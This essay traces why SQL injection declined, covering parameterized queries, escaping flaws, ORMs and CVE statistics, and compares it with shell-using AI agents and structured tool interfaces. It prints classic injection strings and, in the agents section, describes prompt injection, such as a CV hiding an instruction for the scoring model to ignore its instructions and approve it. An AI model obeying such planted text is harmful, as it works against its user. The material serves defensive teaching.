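# What the decline of SQL injection teaches about structured tool interfaces for agents

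## What do a SQL query and an agent's shell command have in common?

SQL injection is a flaw in which input meant as data changes the structure of a database command. SQL, the Structured Query Language, is the standard language for reading and changing relational databases. It dates from the 1970s, a generation before websites began building queries from user input. By the mid-2000s the flaw was widespread. *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) cites a Gartner study of more than 300 websites, most of which could have been vulnerable. SQL injection is now uncommon in well-maintained web applications. AI systems that run commands on a computer have a weakness that looks much the same, which raises the questions of what made SQL injection rarer and whether the same remedies would work again.

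### A login form

The University of Wisconsin's *SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), a textbook chapter, takes its main example from a real system that its authors examined for security. A login page collects a user name and a password. The program joins them to some fixed text to make a query:

```
"SELECT * FROM members WHERE u='" + user + "' AND p='" + pwd + "'"
```

If the administrator types `admin` and `secret`, the database receives this:

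```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE u='admin' AND p='secret'
```

The query requests every row of the members table in which both the name and the password match. The program lets the visitor in if at least one row comes back. (Storing passwords in readable form is a serious mistake of its own; the chapter does it to keep the example short.)

An attacker who does not know the password can type `' OR 'x'='x` in its place. The database then receives a different query:

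```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE u='admin' AND p='' OR 'x'='x'
```

The first quotation mark in the attacker's text closes the string that the developer opened, and the database parses what follows as SQL. Because AND takes precedence over OR, the condition now means "either the name is admin and the password is empty, or x equals x". The second half is true of every row, so the query returns the whole table. The program finds at least one row and logs the attacker in as administrator.

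Halfond et al. describe one of many variations, in which the attacker types `' or 1=1 --` as the user name. Two dashes begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the password check that follows. Another input, `'; drop table users --`, adds a second command that deletes the `users` table if the database accepts several commands in one string. The hostile text can also come from stored data. An attacker can register as `admin'--`, which the application stores harmlessly. When the application later builds a password-change query from the stored name, the query resets the administrator's password.

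The Wisconsin chapter lists three conditions for the attack: the program assembles the command while it runs, part of the text comes from outside, and the program fails to reject or neutralise dangerous characters in that text. Programmers at first mostly worked on the last condition, for instance by escaping, or marking special characters so that the database treats them as plain text. A parameterized query removes the second condition. The developer writes `u = ? AND p = ?` as constant text and passes the name and password separately, so the database never parses them as SQL.

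SQL injection became public on Christmas Day 1998, in issue 54 of the hacker magazine Phrack. Jeff Forristal wrote the article, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), under the alias rain.forest.puppy, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) calls it the first publicized mention of the attack, or at least what people believe to be the first. Forristal's article does not use the name "SQL injection", but it describes how people could "piggyback SQL commands" onto a website's own queries to Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5. A colleague had told Microsoft, and by Forristal's account the company answered that this was not a problem.

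Some Microsoft web pages of the time already escaped quotation marks by doubling them. But numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker could type `5551212 select * from table1` into a phone number field and the database would run both commands. Forristal recommended escaping and number checks, but added that it was best to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the user's input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. The first article on the flaw therefore already included a version of the fix. Attacks still kept growing until around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

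### The same fault in a shell

CS 161's *SQL Injection*, from a textbook for a Berkeley security course, treats the attack as a special case of code injection, which can occur wherever a program uses outside input as part of the code it runs. Code injection can also occur in the operating-system shell, which is an interpreter, as a database is. A shell such as bash splits a line of text into words and runs the programs that the line names. Some punctuation has a special meaning. A semicolon ends one command and starts another, and a vertical bar feeds the output of one program into the next.

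MITRE's *CWE-78* is the entry for OS command injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. (SQL injection is CWE-89.) One of its examples is a small program that lets trainee administrators look at protected files without being able to change them. The program takes a file name, puts the word `cat` in front of it, and hands the line to the shell. `cat` is the standard command for displaying a file. With an ordinary file name the shell receives:

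```
cat notes.txt
```

A trainee who enters `;rm -rf /` as the file name produces this instead:

```
cat ;rm -rf /
```

The semicolon plays the same role as the quotation mark in the login form. It ends the developer's command, and the shell then runs the trainee's command to delete every file on the machine. The program needs full administrative rights to open protected files, so the injected command runs with those rights too.

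The fix is similar too. Most programming languages can start a program from an argument array, which passes the program's name and each argument separately, with no shell to parse them. The University of Wisconsin's *Command Injection Attacks* (2025) demonstrates this with a script that sends e-mail. Given the recipient `badguy@evil.com; rm -rf /`, the shell version wipes the disk, while the array version fails to send a message to an invalid address.

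Filtering the input is less reliable, as another real system in the same chapter shows. A website sent delivery notices by passing the customer's address to an old Unix mail program. The developers had blocked semicolons, quotation marks and other characters special to the shell in the address, but they overlooked the mail program's own special characters. With a certain option on, the program runs any line of a message that begins with `~!` as a shell command. The reviewers found that an attacker could turn this option on through the address field and then put a command in the optional message to the recipient.

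### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent is a model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the ordinary software around the model that offers it tools, carries out its requests and controls when the loop ends. In the broad sense, "harness" covers everything in the agent except the model, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions.

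A tool call is the model's request for one action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the AI company's documentation for developers, sets out the loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its arguments.
3. A piece of ordinary code, the handler, carries out the operation.
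4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The model never runs anything itself, so there is always conventional software between its text and the computer. The people who write that software decide what it accepts.

An agent's tool often accepts a shell command. The main argument of Anthropic's *Bash tool* is `command`, a line the model writes for the application to run in a bash session. OpenAI also offers its models a shell tool, but warns that arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and that developers should always run them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

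The alternative is a structured tool interface: a set of named operations with typed arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses a weather tool as its example, with one field for the location and one for the unit of temperature. A tool for deleting a directory could follow the same pattern. Suppose an agent has to delete a directory called `old build`, with a space in the name:

| | Shell string | Structured call |
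|---|---|---|
| Tool | `bash` | `delete_directory` |
| What the model writes | `{"command": "rm -rf 'old build'"}` | `{"path": "old build"}` |
| What the model decides | the program, its options, the quoting and the name | the name |
| What parses the text as a command | the shell | nothing, if the handler calls a library function |

The shell command and the structured call are both tool calls with named fields, but they differ in what the fields contain. If the model leaves out the inner quotation marks in the shell command, the shell reads `old build` as two names and deletes `old` and `build` instead. As with the login form, data is treated as syntax, but here it can happen without an attacker. The structured call keeps the name in one piece. Its handler can only delete a directory, and it can first check that the directory belongs to the project. It can still delete the wrong directory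 if the model names the wrong one.

It is hard to get the same narrowness by inspecting shell strings afterwards. Anthropic's sample code for the bash tool includes a check that allows nine commands, most of them for reading files, and rejects operators such as `|` when they stand as separate words. According to the documentation, `cat data.txt|grep x` gets through because it has no spaces around the operator. The documentation describes the check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine. The check also allows `find`, which can delete what it finds, so `find build -delete` passes and removes the directory.

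### Who writes the command

The two cases differ, however, in who writes the command. In a web application, a trusted developer writes the query in advance and an untrusted stranger supplies a value. Because the boundary between their contributions is known before the program runs, a parameterized query can keep them apart. An agent with a shell writes the whole command at the moment of use, including the program, options, operators and file names. The command has no fixed part for a value to break out of and no placeholder for a value to fill.

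MITRE's entry already makes this distinction in its two subtypes of command injection, though it doesn't mention agents. In the first, the application is meant to run a fixed program and takes only an argument from outside, such as the file name for `cat`. In the second, the application takes an entire command and passes it to the operating system. MITRE explains the second as an oversight by a programmer who never meant to give an untrusted party access to the command, whereas an agent's shell tool accepts entire commands by design.

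Parameterized queries therefore can't be applied directly to a shell tool. A developer first has to decide which operations the agent needs and write them in advance, so that the model supplies only values. The result is a structured tool interface, which works only for the operations its developer foresaw.

The model also fits neither of the old roles. It isn't an outsider, because it acts for its user, but its output depends on everything it has read, and outsiders may have written some of that. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text in the material a model reads that steers it against the wishes of its user or developer. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in theirs telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A database can keep commands and values apart because it handles them differently.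 A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve prompt injection the way parameterized queries solved SQL injection, and he therefore considers the comparison between the two attacks dangerous.

His warning applies especially to agents that have a shell. A hidden instruction in a web page can lead the model to write a well-formed, correctly quoted command that does what the attacker wants, and the shell parses it exactly as written. Structured tools would not remove the hidden instruction or the model's susceptibility to it, but they can limit what the model can do next.

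The history of SQL injection is still relevant to how developers might come to adopt such tools. A fix was published in 1998, but attacks grew for another decade, so knowing the fix was not enough. Four changes may explain the later decline. Libraries and frameworks began to produce safe queries by default. Programmers learned to recognise the flaw, and scanners and code checkers found it where they had missed it. Companies also faced the prospect of having to pay for a breach.

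## Has SQL injection declined, and by which measure?

SQL injection is now uncommon in the web applications that security companies test, yet people report more cases of it than they did in the 2000s. The two statements rest on different measures. Four are in common use:

- the number of SQL injection flaws that people report each year
- their share of all reported flaws
- the share of tested applications that have at least one
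- the number of flaws with evidence of real attacks

People who say that SQL injection has declined usually mean that fewer applications have it. There is much less public data on tested applications than on vulnerability reports.

### Reports since 1998

Figures on reported vulnerabilities come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to each record, such as the severity and type of weakness.

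In *Have things changed now?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012) analysed the 39,081 NVD entries from 1998 to 2009. They set aside 1,301 for which they could find no disclosure date, and classified the rest by CWE number and by searching the descriptions for "SQL injection". They found 4,825 SQL injection records, about one in eight. The yearly number was low until 2004, then rose steeply until 2006. The number in 2009 was comparable to that in 2006, although the researchers had expected a bell curve, with reports falling once developers took countermeasures.

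The yearly number of SQL injection records fell after 2008, even though the CVE list as a whole was growing. Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations* that the 2008 total of 1,101 remained the highest until 2022. In 2022 the number more than doubled, and it has kept rising. Helme, in *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, counted 3,758 in the raw data behind MITRE's latest annual ranking of weaknesses, which covers 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) puts the increase over the previous year at almost 1,000.

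| Period | SQL injection records | Share of all records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2009 | 4,825 | 12.8% | Scholte and colleagues |
| 2008 | 1,101 | – | Dennis and colleagues |
| 2021 | 741 | – | Dennis and colleagues |
| 2022 | 1,789 | 7.1% | Dennis and colleagues |
| 1999–2023 | 11,766 | 5.9% | Dennis and colleagues |
| June 2024–June 2025 | 3,758 | 9.6% | Helme, MITRE |

The shares in the top and bottom rows are calculated from the counts. Subtracting the records up to 2009 from those up to 2023 suggests that SQL injection made up roughly 4% of new records between those years, though the two studies classified records differently. On these numbers, the share fell by about two thirds after 2009 and has since regained much of that. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts*, which charts the types of weakness in CVE records over time, describes SQL injection's share as persistent.

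The share also depends on what else people report. The Linux kernel team began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024. It treats any bug as a possible security bug, so it gives numbers to bugs that may turn out to have no security consequences. By 2025 it was the third-largest issuer, according to *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026). Kernel records lower the share of every type of web flaw, even if web applications haven't changed.

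### From popular applications to obscure ones

The number of SQL injection reports can stay flat while the flaw disappears from widely used software, if it turns up in obscure software instead. Scholte and colleagues tested this by searching Wikipedia for each affected application and its vendor, and classed the application as popular if either had an article. Of the applications with an SQL injection record, 328 were popular and 2,693 were not, and the popular share shrank over the years.

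They did the same for cross-site scripting, a flaw in which an attacker's input runs as a script in other visitors' browsers. It affected 676 popular applications and 2,573 unpopular ones, and here the share of popular ones stayed roughly constant for six years.

Wikipedia is a crude test of popularity, and the researchers had no figures for how many applications of each kind existed. A boom in small web applications would have lowered well-known applications' share of SQL injection vulnerabilities even if those applications had not improved. But it should also have lowered their share of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, and that share did not fall. This is a reason to think that well-known applications did get better at preventing SQL injection.

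The researchers also tested whether the count had stayed flat because the easy flaws had gone and testers were now finding difficult ones. They collected published attack strings for 2,632 vulnerabilities of both types and looked for signs of evasion, such as an encoded quotation mark or a comment placed inside an SQL keyword to get it past a filter. Most of the strings showed none. Evasion became slightly more common for SQL injection, perhaps because some developers had added weak filters. The researchers concluded that most of the affected applications did not check their input at all.

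Reports stayed high because more and more applications, from more and more vendors, had their first one. Few applications had more than one report, and the number that did had been falling slightly since 2006, so a few bad applications did not account for the total.

The study also traced 52 confirmed SQL injection flaws in the ten open-source applications with the most reports, including WordPress, Joomla and phpBB. Of these, 22 were in the first release and 30 came with later versions. Flaws from the first release took an average of two years to discover, compared with 4.33 years for cross-site scripting, and none of the SQL injection reports from 2009 concerned a first release. Scholte and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller amount of code that developers have to protect. Only part of a web application's code queries the database, whereas almost any page can display user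 input. Affected applications had an average of 3.45 input parameters vulnerable to SQL injection and 4.88 vulnerable to cross-site scripting.

The researchers also found that applications with cross-site scripting tended not to have SQL injection, and they suggest that developers may have been guarding against one flaw and neglecting the other. The correlation is weak evidence for this because the calculation appears to cover only applications with at least one of the two flaws. In such a group, every application without one flaw must have the other, so the correlation would be negative whatever developers did.

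### Why reports rose again

MITRE allows other organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue CVE numbers. The WordPress security companies Wordfence and Patchstack gained this right in June 2021, and the vulnerability database VulDB did so at the end of that year. In 2022, SQL injection records jumped from 741 to 1,789. Jericho works with a different database, Flashpoint's VulnDB, in which the total number of vulnerabilities of all types fell by 591 between 2021 and 2022. The timing suggests that the jump had more to do with who was reporting than with how developers were writing queries.

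By 2025 Patchstack was the largest issuer of CVEs, followed by VulDB. The analyst Jerry Gamblin calls this the "WordPress Effect", according to the technology news site The Stack. Users of WordPress, a program for running websites, extend it with plugins from thousands of independent developers, many of whom write their own database queries. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) counts 8,223 new vulnerabilities in WordPress software in 2024, about 68% more than the year before.

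Dennis and colleagues observed that most of the 2022 reports concerned WordPress applications. WordPress probably accounts for a smaller share of the latest total. Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025) puts SQL injection below 10% of WordPress vulnerabilities. Even a tenth of Wordfence's 8,223 vulnerabilities would be about 820, or a little over a fifth of the 3,758 records in MITRE's data. The periods and databases don't match exactly, but the difference from 2022 is large.

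Small projects in PHP, the programming language of WordPress and many older websites, could account for some of it. Jericho describes hobby programs that no business is likely to use. The developer copies one, changes its appearance and publishes it under a new name, and researchers request a separate CVE for each copy although the code is 99% identical. Jericho calls this "farming" and says that MITRE does nothing to check for it. There were 48,175 CVEs in 2025 but only 44,146 vulnerabilities in VulnDB, which covers every CVE, so at least 4,000 of the CVEs did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. It is unknown how many of those were for SQL injection.

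SQL injection still turns up in business software as well as hobby projects. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a record from October 2026 for ERPNext, a program that companies use for accounting and stock control. Anyone with a low-privilege account could send it requests that extracted sensitive information from the database.

Yearly totals can also change with the delay between reporting a vulnerability and publishing its CVE. Dennis and colleagues read all 1,775 SQL injection CVEs published in 2022 and found that 268 had been reported in earlier years, including one with a CVE number from 2013.

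The same records decide SQL injection's place in MITRE's annual ranking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts it second, up from third, behind cross-site scripting. This was still the current edition on MITRE's site in September 2026. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

```
score = frequency × severity × 100
frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)
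```

The count is the number of CVE records with that weakness. Severity is the average score of those records on a standard scale, adjusted in the same way to lie between 0 and 1. With Helme's counts, cross-site scripting has a frequency of 1 because its 7,303 records are the most for any weakness. SQL injection has a frequency of about 0.51, and OS command injection, with 748 records, about 0.10. The formula doesn't account for how many people use the affected software, so a flaw in a student's abandoned guestbook adds as much to the frequency as a flaw in a bank's website.

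The 2025 list is harder to compare with earlier editions because MITRE stopped grouping detailed categories into a simplified set of 130. Out-of-bounds write, a memory error that ranked above SQL injection in 2024, dropped to fifth, while three narrower kinds of buffer overflow entered the list separately. The new method doesn't fully explain SQL injection's rise, because adding the records for all three overflows back to out-of-bounds write gives 2,572, well short of SQL injection's 3,758.

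### How many applications have the flaw?

Vulnerability reports can't show what share of applications are vulnerable, because nobody knows how many were examined and found to be sound. Companies that test software for their customers do have that number. Gartner's study from the mid-2000s suggested that most websites could be vulnerable. Veracode, which scans its customers' code for flaws, found SQL injection in about 32% of web applications in 2011 and 2012, with no decline over the period.

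The largest recent collection comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications by Veracode and other companies. Contributors report how many applications they tested and how many had at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with 4,000 instances of a flaw counts the same as one with four. OWASP classes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact" and cross-site scripting as "high frequency/low impact".

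These labels come without percentages, but *OWASP Top 10 A03:2021*, from the previous edition, gives an average incidence of 3% and a maximum of 19% for the weaknesses in the injection category. SQL injection was one of them, so its rate should have been no higher than 19%, compared with Veracode's 32% a decade earlier. This is consistent with a decline, but OWASP and Veracode drew on different customers and tools, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure the size of the decline.

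OWASP's ranking is less useful than its test data. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025, but only because misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved ahead of it. Heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* notes that OWASP broadened the category in 2021 by adding cross-site scripting, without which injection might have dropped out of the top ten. The same article says that SQL injection is far less widespread than it was in the 2000s.

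The two types of data can conflict even within OWASP's list. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (Stearns, 2026), a summary of the 2025 edition, reports more than 62,000 CVEs for injection and 32,654 for broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions they have no right to. Yet broken access control ranks first and injection fifth.

Public source code gives a less favourable picture. Dennis and colleagues searched GitHub for Java, PHP and C# files that run SQL through a popular database library, and collected 4,762,175 files from 944,316 projects. After they removed duplicates and files without SQL, about 2.9 million remained. Of these, 63% built at least one query by joining pieces of text, as the login form in the previous section does. The figure was 42% for Java, 56% for C# and 91% for PHP.

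Joining text into a query is not always a flaw, because the added text may be a constant that outsiders can't change. The search was also biased toward files that run SQL directly, so it would have missed many applications that use an ORM, a library that generates SQL from program objects. Plenty of code on GitHub also never runs on a public website.

To find out how much of the unsafe-looking code was exploitable, the researchers inspected 152 of the applications, including 88 web applications. They focused on queries that take a table or column name from the user, which ordinary parameterized queries cannot handle. They successfully attacked 20 of the 88 web applications: 15 of 40 in PHP, 4 of 21 in Java and 1 of 27 in C#. They also happened to find other kinds of SQL injection in 25 applications. These numbers are minimums because the researchers gave up on any application they could not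 install and exploit within two hours. They started from code that already looked unsafe, so 20 out of 88 is not an estimate for web applications in general.

Most SQL injection flaws in the 2022 CVE records still came from not using parameterized queries, which would have prevented all but the roughly 9% that involved table or column names. In many of the preventable cases, the application already used a library that offered parameterized queries.

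### Known attacks, and OS command injection

Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists CVEs with evidence of real attacks. MITRE ranks the weaknesses behind these CVEs separately, which allows a comparison between SQL injection and OS command injection.

The 2024 figures come from MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) and *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*. The 2025 ranking of exploited weaknesses is in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026).

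| | SQL injection | OS command injection |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, June 2024–June 2025 | 3,758 | 748 |
| Share of all records | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Rank in the Top 25, 2024 | 3rd | 7th |
| Rank in the Top 25, 2025 | 2nd | 9th |
| Known-exploited CVEs, 2024 list | 4 | 6 |
| Known-exploited CVEs, 2025 list | 4 | 20 |
| Rank among exploited weaknesses, 2024 | 8th | 3rd |
| Rank among exploited weaknesses, 2025 | outside the top ten | 1st |

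About one in 940 SQL injection records from the latest period is in the KEV catalogue, compared with one in 37 for OS command injection. We would expect a low rate for SQL injection if many of the reports concern software that hardly anyone runs, since attackers have little to gain there. Command injection also gives an attacker immediate control of a machine. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) lists other factors that could make the two rankings differ, such as how easily code scanners find a weakness and how easily defenders notice an attack.

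SQL injection's disappearance from the top ten of the exploited list means little, because the list covers only 182 CVEs. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) notes that the weakness in eleventh place had only four records and that below tenth place a single record can change the order. KEV also counts vulnerabilities rather than victims, so the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, counts once even though it exposed the data of thousands of organisations in 2023. The catalogue began in 2021, so it can't show whether attackers use SQL injection less than they did in the 2000s.

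OS command injection is an imperfect control group for SQL injection. It also has a long-known fix, the argument array, and it remains a serious problem. But much of it occurs in routers and other network equipment, which different companies build and customers seldom update. A difference between the two series could come from the products as easily as from the fixes.

### What could explain the decline

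The test data and the shift away from popular software both suggest that SQL injection has become rarer in well-maintained applications. The cause is harder to establish because the changes named earlier, from safe defaults to the cost of breaches, all happened over roughly the same years, and a yearly total can't separate their effects.

Some of the decline may also have had little to do with security. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security company NVISO, draws on the experience of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. It observes that hardly anyone now develops an application entirely from scratch, and that frameworks often handle storing data and displaying output. A developer who uses an ORM to save time writes less SQL by hand and so has fewer chances to make a mistake, even if they don't know about SQL injection.

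Hosted platforms could have had a similar effect. A shop that once paid someone to build its website can now rent one from a company that maintains the same code for all its customers and can fix a flaw for all of them at once. Flaws in such services often get no CVE, because customers have nothing to install or update. A move to hosted platforms would thus tend to reduce both the number of vulnerable sites and the number of reports about those that remain.

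The test data are also biased. Organisations that pay for scanning are probably more careful than those that don't, and they can fix what the scanner finds before the next test. A falling rate among them may therefore be weak evidence of a decline elsewhere. The rate can also change for commercial reasons, such as when a scanning company gains many new customers with old code.

We can learn more about causes by comparing flaws or technologies within the same period than by looking at totals. Public lists of common programming errors included both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and researchers built tools to detect both. Yet only SQL injection shifted away from popular applications before 2010, so awareness and scanning are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The shift may have happened because developers could fix SQL injection in one limited part of the code. Alternatively, companies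 may have treated it as more urgent because it can expose an entire database.

In the GitHub study, researchers could exploit 38% of the PHP web applications through table and column names, but only 4% of those in C#. This suggests that programmers' tools matter, although the samples were small and PHP also attracts different programmers and projects than C#.

Scholte and colleagues had already recommended in 2012 that languages and platforms prevent injection by design, so that developers would not have to think about it. They thought testing finished applications for flaws was not working well, and years of awareness campaigns had not stopped developers from making simple mistakes. Their data ended in 2009, too early to show whether prevention by design would work.

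## How do parameterized queries and ORMs prevent injection, and what do they leave open?

Parameterized queries, and the ORMs that generate them, are the closest web developers have come to the prevention by design that Scholte and colleagues asked for. But both mainly protect values, such as names and dates. Developers have to protect the rest of the query in other ways, and several serious flaws from 2025 and 2026 were in code that handles those other parts.

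### How binding works

A database takes several steps to answer a query. It parses the text into a tree of clauses and conditions, looks up the tables and columns that the tree mentions, plans how to fetch the rows, and carries out the plan. When an application sends a finished query as one string, the database does all of this in one go. A prepared statement, the usual implementation of a parameterized query, divides the work:

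1. The application sends a template with a placeholder, usually a question mark, for each value.
2. The database parses the template.
3. The application sends the values, and the database binds each one to its placeholder.
4. The database runs the statement, using the bound values where the placeholders stand.

Databases differ in when they plan a query. Pachot, in *When are PostgreSQL prepared statements fully prepared for execution?*, describes the basic idea as optimizing a statement once and then running the same plan many times with different values. In that version, the database fixes the plan before it receives any values. But according to *PREPARE*, a page in the PostgreSQL manual, PostgreSQL waits until execution to plan, so the plan can depend on the values. It might use an index to find a rare surname but read the whole table for a common one. The protection still holds because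 the database parses the template before planning, and the plan can only carry out what the template specifies.

With a prepared statement, the login form from the first section sends this template:

```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE u = ? AND p = ?
```

Suppose the attacker again enters `admin` and `' OR 'x'='x`. The database compares the administrator's password with an eleven-character string that contains quotation marks. Unless that string is the password, no row matches and the login fails. The quotation marks have no special effect because the string never goes through the SQL parser.

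The other inputs fail in the same way. The database treats `' or 1=1 --` as a user name and looks for a member who has it. If someone registers as `admin'--` and later changes their password, a parameterized query changes the password of `admin'--` and leaves the administrator's alone. The password-change query has to use placeholders too, because binding a value when the application stores it doesn't protect a later query that joins the same value into its text.

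### What counts as an injection

The parse tree also provides a general definition of the flaw. This is the condition that the developer of the login form intended:

```
AND
├── u = (name)
└── p = (password)
```

And this is the condition that the database built from the attacker's text in the original version:

```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── u = 'admin'
│   └── p = ''
└── 'x' = 'x'
```

An ordinary password changes the contents of one branch, while the attacker's password adds a branch and puts a new operator at the top. An injection occurs when input changes the command's structure in this way.

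Ray and Ligatti made the idea more precise in 2012 by classifying every symbol in a query as code or noncode, as Dennis, Ligatti and colleagues explain in their GitHub study. Code defines the computation and includes keywords such as SELECT, operators such as `=`, and the names of tables and columns. Complete strings, numbers and dates are noncode. Outsiders may supply only noncode. The attacker's password breaks this rule because it adds an OR and an equals sign to the query's code.

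This definition doesn't depend on the sender's intentions or on a list of dangerous characters. When a member called O'Brien uses the original login form, the apostrophe ends the developer's string early, just as the attacker's input does, and the database will probably report a syntax error. Copying only some kinds of text doesn't avoid the problem either. *Defending Against Web Application Attacks* (Mitropoulos, Louridas and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Ray and Ligatti that every application that copies untrusted input verbatim into a program it generates is vulnerable to code injection.

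### Why escaping is weaker

Escaping is meant to achieve the same result, but the application still sends the command and the values as one string. The escaping rules have to match how the database parses that string. If a mismatch makes the database end a value too early, it parses the rest of the value as SQL.

The right way to escape a value depends on where it goes. Doubling quotation marks works inside a string but not for numbers, as Forristal's phone number example showed. MySQL, another common database, encloses column names in backticks and gives backslashes no special meaning there. In a LIKE condition, which searches for a pattern, the percent sign is a wildcard. WordPress has a function for escaping such patterns, `esc_like`, but according to its documentation the developer must still escape or bind the result before using it in a query. Dennis and colleagues point out that a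 developer could reasonably assume the output is already safe. For some years PHP escaped incoming data automatically, before the program had determined where the data would go.

Escaping can also fail if it doesn't account for the character set. In GBK, an encoding for Chinese, some characters take two bytes, and the second byte can be the same as the code for a backslash. An attacker can put a suitable byte just before a quotation mark. Escaping code that doesn't account for GBK then inserts a backslash between them, and the database reads the byte and the backslash as one Chinese character. This leaves the quotation mark unescaped, so it ends the string. *SQL Injection using Emulated Prepared Statements (the default) in PHP PDO_MYSQL* (spaze, 2014) demonstrates such an attack.

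Even if every escaping function is correct, a developer has to apply one to every value in every query, and a single omission can allow injection. WordPress's core code had such a gap until July 2026. According to the security company Rapid7, WordPress took a web interface parameter listing authors to exclude from a search and inserted it directly into the SQL if it arrived as text. A separate validation step normally prevented this, but a bug in the handling of batched requests let attackers skip it. They could then create an administrator account without logging in. Attacks began shortly after the vulnerability was announced, according to *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026).

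Developers can forget to use a placeholder, just as they can forget to escape a variable, but the missing placeholder is easier to spot. A query with placeholders is usually constant text, so a variable joined onto it stands out. With escaping, safe and unsafe queries both join text to variables, so a reviewer has to trace each variable back to check whether an earlier line escaped it.

### Drivers that only imitate binding

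Some libraries offer placeholders to the developer but use escaping underneath. The best-known is PDO, PHP's standard library for connecting to databases. Its MySQL driver fills in the placeholders itself by default and sends MySQL a finished query. PT SWARM's *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, compares MySQL's logs for the same lookup in both modes:

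| Emulation | What MySQL receives |
|---|---|
| On (the default) | `SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE id = '1'` |
| Off | the template `SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE id = ?`, then the value 1 |

PDO's drivers for PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server use real prepared statements unless the developer asks for emulation.

PDO has to find the placeholders before it can fill them in. A question mark inside a comment or a quoted name isn't a placeholder, so PDO has its own small SQL parser, which sometimes interprets a query differently from MySQL's. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) describes an attack that exploits one such difference. In the example, a program lets visitors choose which column to display. It puts the column name in backticks, correctly escapes any backticks inside it, and uses a placeholder for the other value.

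The attacker includes a question mark and a zero byte in the column name. The question mark should count as part of the name, but the zero byte causes PDO's parser to treat it as a placeholder. PDO then inserts the attacker's other value in the middle of the column name. PDO escapes that value for use in a string, which gives no protection inside a column name. In PHP 8.3 and earlier, the attack doesn't need the zero byte, because PDO used one parser for all databases and that parser ignored backticks.

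Turning off emulation stops the attack, and Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a security consultancy, recommends doing so. It also recommends setting the character set explicitly, because some driver versions may ignore the emulation setting.

A driver that always uses real prepared statements can still damage a query before sending it to the database. PT SWARM found that PDO's driver for Firebird, a less common database, took each query apart and reassembled it before preparing it. It copied the pieces with a function that stops at a zero byte. If a correctly escaped string contained a zero byte, the driver dropped the closing quotation mark, and text from the next value could run as SQL. PHP's maintainers fixed this in May 2026.

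Both attacks require a developer to put outside text into the template by hand and then prepare it. Neither attack works if the template is constant and every value has a placeholder.

### How an ORM writes the query

An ORM lets a developer describe tables as classes in an ordinary programming language. In Django, a popular web framework for Python, the login check could look like this:

```
Member.objects.filter(u=name, p=password)
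```

Django turns this into a query along these lines, with `%s` as the placeholder:

```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE u = %s AND p = %s
```

An ORM passes a user's name and password to the database driver separately from the SQL. It takes the table and column names from the developer's class definition. Because the developer writes no SQL, they can't accidentally join the password into a query string.

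Heise online attributes SQL injection's decline partly to the use of ORMs and partly to wider knowledge of prepared statements. Many applications now communicate with their database only through an ORM such as Hibernate, Entity Framework Core or Doctrine, which makes injection much more difficult but not impossible. An ORM also concentrates the risk, because a mistake in it affects every application that uses it until that application installs a fix. The ORM's maintainers can provide that fix to all of them in one update.

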